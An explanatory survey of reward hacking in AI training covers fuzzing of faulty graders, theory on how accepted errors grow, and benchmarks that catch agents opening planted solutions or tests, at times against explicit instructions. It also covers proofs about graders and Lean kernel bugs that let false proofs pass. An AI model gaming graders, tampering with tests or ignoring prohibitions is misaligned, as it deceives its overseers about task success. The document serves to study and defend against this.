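Before training a model, designers can fuzz the grader by feeding it many generated inputs to look for wrong answers it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three kinds of grader, for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls, and short programs. Ray wrote a deliberately buggy version and a strict version of each and gave both the same answers, most of them wrong. The buggy arithmetic grader, for instance, accepted any text whose first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong.

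Over ten runs, the buggy graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none, though Ray notes that this holds only for the generated cases. The high rates don't measure how faulty real graders are, because Ray planted the bugs and chose wrong answers to match those bugs.

Ray also added the strict checks one at a time. The last column below, which is not from Ray's study, gives the highest probability of an accepted error on a task where the checks still accept some wrong answer.

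| Checks in the tool-call grader | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 | Highest probability of an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 | 1 |
| + tool name | 374 | 1 |
| + argument values | 187 | 1 |
| + no extra fields | 124 | 1 |
| + no duplicate fields | 62 | 1 |
| + nothing but one JSON object | 0 | unknown |

Fixing most of the bugs lowers the acceptance rate by a factor of seven but does not lower the maximum reward. Ray's adaptive search shows why. It kept the answers that the buggy grader accepted and the strict one rejected, then varied them. After one round, every answer it generated for all three graders was of this kind. Another search, which used only the buggy arithmetic grader's reward, ended with an average reward of 0.967, but the strict grader accepted 15.4% of its answers.

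Existing graders had fewer problems. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on the format the task requires. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them, so the test doesn't measure how it judges calls it can parse.

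Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. They wrote rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Its true score balanced how many of the cited features mattered against how many of the features that mattered were cited.

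They then built seven faulty graders. One checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowers its score, although it lowers the true score. If three features matter and the model cites those and five others, this grader gives it 1, while the true score is about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues first measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

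| Grader used in training | Selection error | Final score from that grader | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Did it cite the features that matter? | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model trained with the sufficiency grader learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The grader that checked only the decision had the largest selection error but did less damage, because nearly every answer received the full reward and 137 of the 150 training steps therefore had no reward differences to learn from. Predicting the outcome thus required both the selection error and a short trial run to measure how often the reward reached its maximum. In ten further runs, the sufficiency grader always produced a lower true score than the exact grader.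 The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

An audit of sampled explanations gives another lower bound, but this task is small enough to compute an upper bound. With ten features, there are 1,024 possible sets of citations and about 127 million pairs of a situation and a set. A computer could compare the two scores for every pair and find the largest possible overstatement for a given set of rules. Arunkumar and colleagues did not do this calculation. Few tasks for language models have such a short list of possible answers.

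### How accepted errors grow in training

When a grader accepts an error that a model rarely makes, training can turn that error into the model's usual answer. Moya and colleagues work out when this happens for a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts the model's answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The model is correct with probability p(1 − q), but its reward is p.

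Suppose training raises p from 0.6 to 0.9. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of a correct answer still improves, from 0.42 to 0.45. If q rises to 0.6, that probability falls to 0.36, and the model has gained reward by getting worse at the task. In general, writing ṗ and q̇ for rates of change, correctness falls whenever

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ.

Whether q grows depends on how the model's parameters connect different answers. Let s_G be the direction in which a change of parameters raises the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and define s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers in the same way. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows precisely when

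(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, which limits the growth of accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, because a model that makes more accepted errors also gets more of its reward from them.

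The starting share of errors can therefore determine the result. In a simple simulated choice problem, correctness improved throughout when q started at 0.1. It rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when q started at 0.5.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

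In general, the training record alone cannot show whether the grading program has accepted wrong answers, for much the same reason as with corrupted reward channels. The rewards would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so any alarm that uses only the record would go off just as often in that case.

Designers need some independent checks of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used such audits to push the model away from the errors they found, while leaving the growth of p unchanged. This raised correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. They also prove an upper bound on q during training, which tends to

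D/(4λκ),

where D limits the pressure towards errors, λ is the strength of the correction and κ measures how effectively it acts on them. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound tends to 5%. The proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, and that the correction stays effective throughout. It also applies to one course of training, so another model trained without the correction could still make the errors every time.

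### Measured cheating rates

Researchers usually have to read an agent's record, or ask another model to read it, to decide whether it cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. They hid solutions, bugs in the game's code, or the opponent's instructions in a simulated file system that agents could access while playing text games. The program recorded a hack whenever an agent used one of these.

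In a test of 12 language models on 21 games, the models hacked in 17.2% of three-game sequences, averaged over the types of exploit. Rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that rarely used one exploit could still use another often. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used a planted bug in 28% of sequences. In separate tests with five models, most hacked more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

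Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 programming and system-administration tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and logged every access to them. Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% when told to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning and in 59.8% when told to avoid unintended solutions. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when explicitly told not to read the folder. Given that same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it could execute the files as long as it didn't read them.

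The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds on reward hacking, because an agent may also use exploits that they did not plant. It is less certain that the rates are lower bounds on unintended reward. The log shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it passed the task because of it. The note in the folder also describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them, so some agents in the runs without a warning may have thought they were allowed to. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its report and offered to redo the work without them.

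More recent models do better on some tests. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in the tracker's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

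Like the exploit rates of earlier models, these numbers don't limit what the next model will do. A successor could use the same exploits more often because its developers trained it differently, or it could find new ones. Even a rate of 0.8% means about eight cheats in every 1,000 such opportunities.

The rate for a single model also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The terminal-task study also ran four of its models on two other tests and found rates of 78–100% on *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

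### What designers could prove

Designers can eliminate some routes to an accepted error. After the agent has stopped, they can copy only its answer to a clean machine and run the grader there, with tests the agent never had access to. If the isolation works, the agent can influence the verdict only through its answer. A filter on tool calls, like the one Baheri and Wei certified for a file system, could also block access to the grader's files during the task.

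Code is harder to isolate than a number, because the grader has to run it. A submitted program might change the tests while they run, or print the text that a poorly designed grader checks for. The program should run in its own process without write access to the grader, and the grader should compare returned values instead of printed text. In Ray's experiment, ignoring printed text cut the number of accepted wrong programs from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0.

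A strict answer format can make an exact bound possible. If the answer must be only a whole number from 0 to 999, a designer can run the grader on all 1,000 possible answers to each task. If the grader accepts only the correct one, the maximum probability that it accepts a wrong answer is 0. This bound doesn't cover cases where the model guesses the correct number or reaches it by bad reasoning. A strict grader can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, but in Ray's comparison, a stricter checker accepted all 40 correct answers and rejected the ten that math-verify had wrongly accepted.

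Random tests give a bound for programs, which have no such short list. Suppose the grader draws m new inputs after the agent has submitted its program, and knows the right output for each. A program that fails on at least a share f of inputs then passes with probability at most

(1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 1% and m = 459, a program that fails on at least 1% of inputs has just under a 1% chance, at most, of passing every test, whatever the agent's policy. If the agent may submit ten times and the grader draws new inputs each time, the chance that any such program passes is at most 10%. But a program that fails on one input in a million passes all 459 tests more than 99.9% of the time, so the bound does not cover rare failures such as a hidden back door.

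For rare failures, designers would have to prove properties of the code. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to a Russian-language report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. The proofs cover single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a model of the Linux operating system.

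Many graders are smaller than these libraries, so proofs about their code now look feasible. The proofs would need to establish more than the absence of crashes, because Ray's buggy graders could accept wrong answers without crashing. For an arithmetic grader, a proof might show that it accepts a text only if the text ends with a marked answer equal to the reference.

Someone has to state that property first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes another Anthropic study, in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, where software breaks an intended rule. It found 11 by reviewing the code alone, 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code should follow, and all 21 when it used informal correctness proofs instead. Fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it, which suggests that Ray's success with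 fuzzing depended heavily on knowing what to look for.

Proof checkers are the graders with the clearest rule, which is to accept a theorem only if it follows from the axioms. *Lean4Lean* (2024) proves parts of a Lean kernel correct in Lean itself, and this work uncovered a bug that let false theorems through, but other such bugs remained. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug.

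Isolation did not help against this bug, which could also be exploited when comparator was used. A second, independently written kernel called nanoda did not have the bug. However, according to Lean's notes, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda. Two graders are therefore safer than one against accidental errors, but an agent that searches for wrong answers a grader will accept can look for one that both accept.

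### What such proofs leave out

A verified kernel is only one part of a grader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. That function is outside the kernel, so a proof about the kernel would not have ruled out the bug.

Even if every part of the program works, the statement it checks may not mean what the designers intended. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example where one line redefines the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel made no mistake, and the official checking tools did not catch the change. A grader can prevent this by fixing the statement and all its definitions in advance and accepting only the proof from the agent.

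The same problem is harder to avoid when the task is to write useful software. A test suite describes the task through examples and a formal specification describes it through rules, but people have to write both. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. A proof can do little to help if the specification is wrong. In the digit task, even if Moya and colleagues had proved that their grader accepts an answer exactly when the last two digits are right, the model would still have learned to get the other digits wrong.

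Many tasks have no specification to check. When a person or another language model judges whether an essay is clear or advice is helpful, designers can't write down the set of wrong answers, so they can't prove that the judge accepts none of them. They can compare the judge with careful human reviews on a sample, but that gives an estimate for the sampled answers, not a bound for every policy. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' seven faulty graders was a language-model judge, and training against it did no measurable harm because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order. They could establish this only because their task had an exact score to compare with the judge's.
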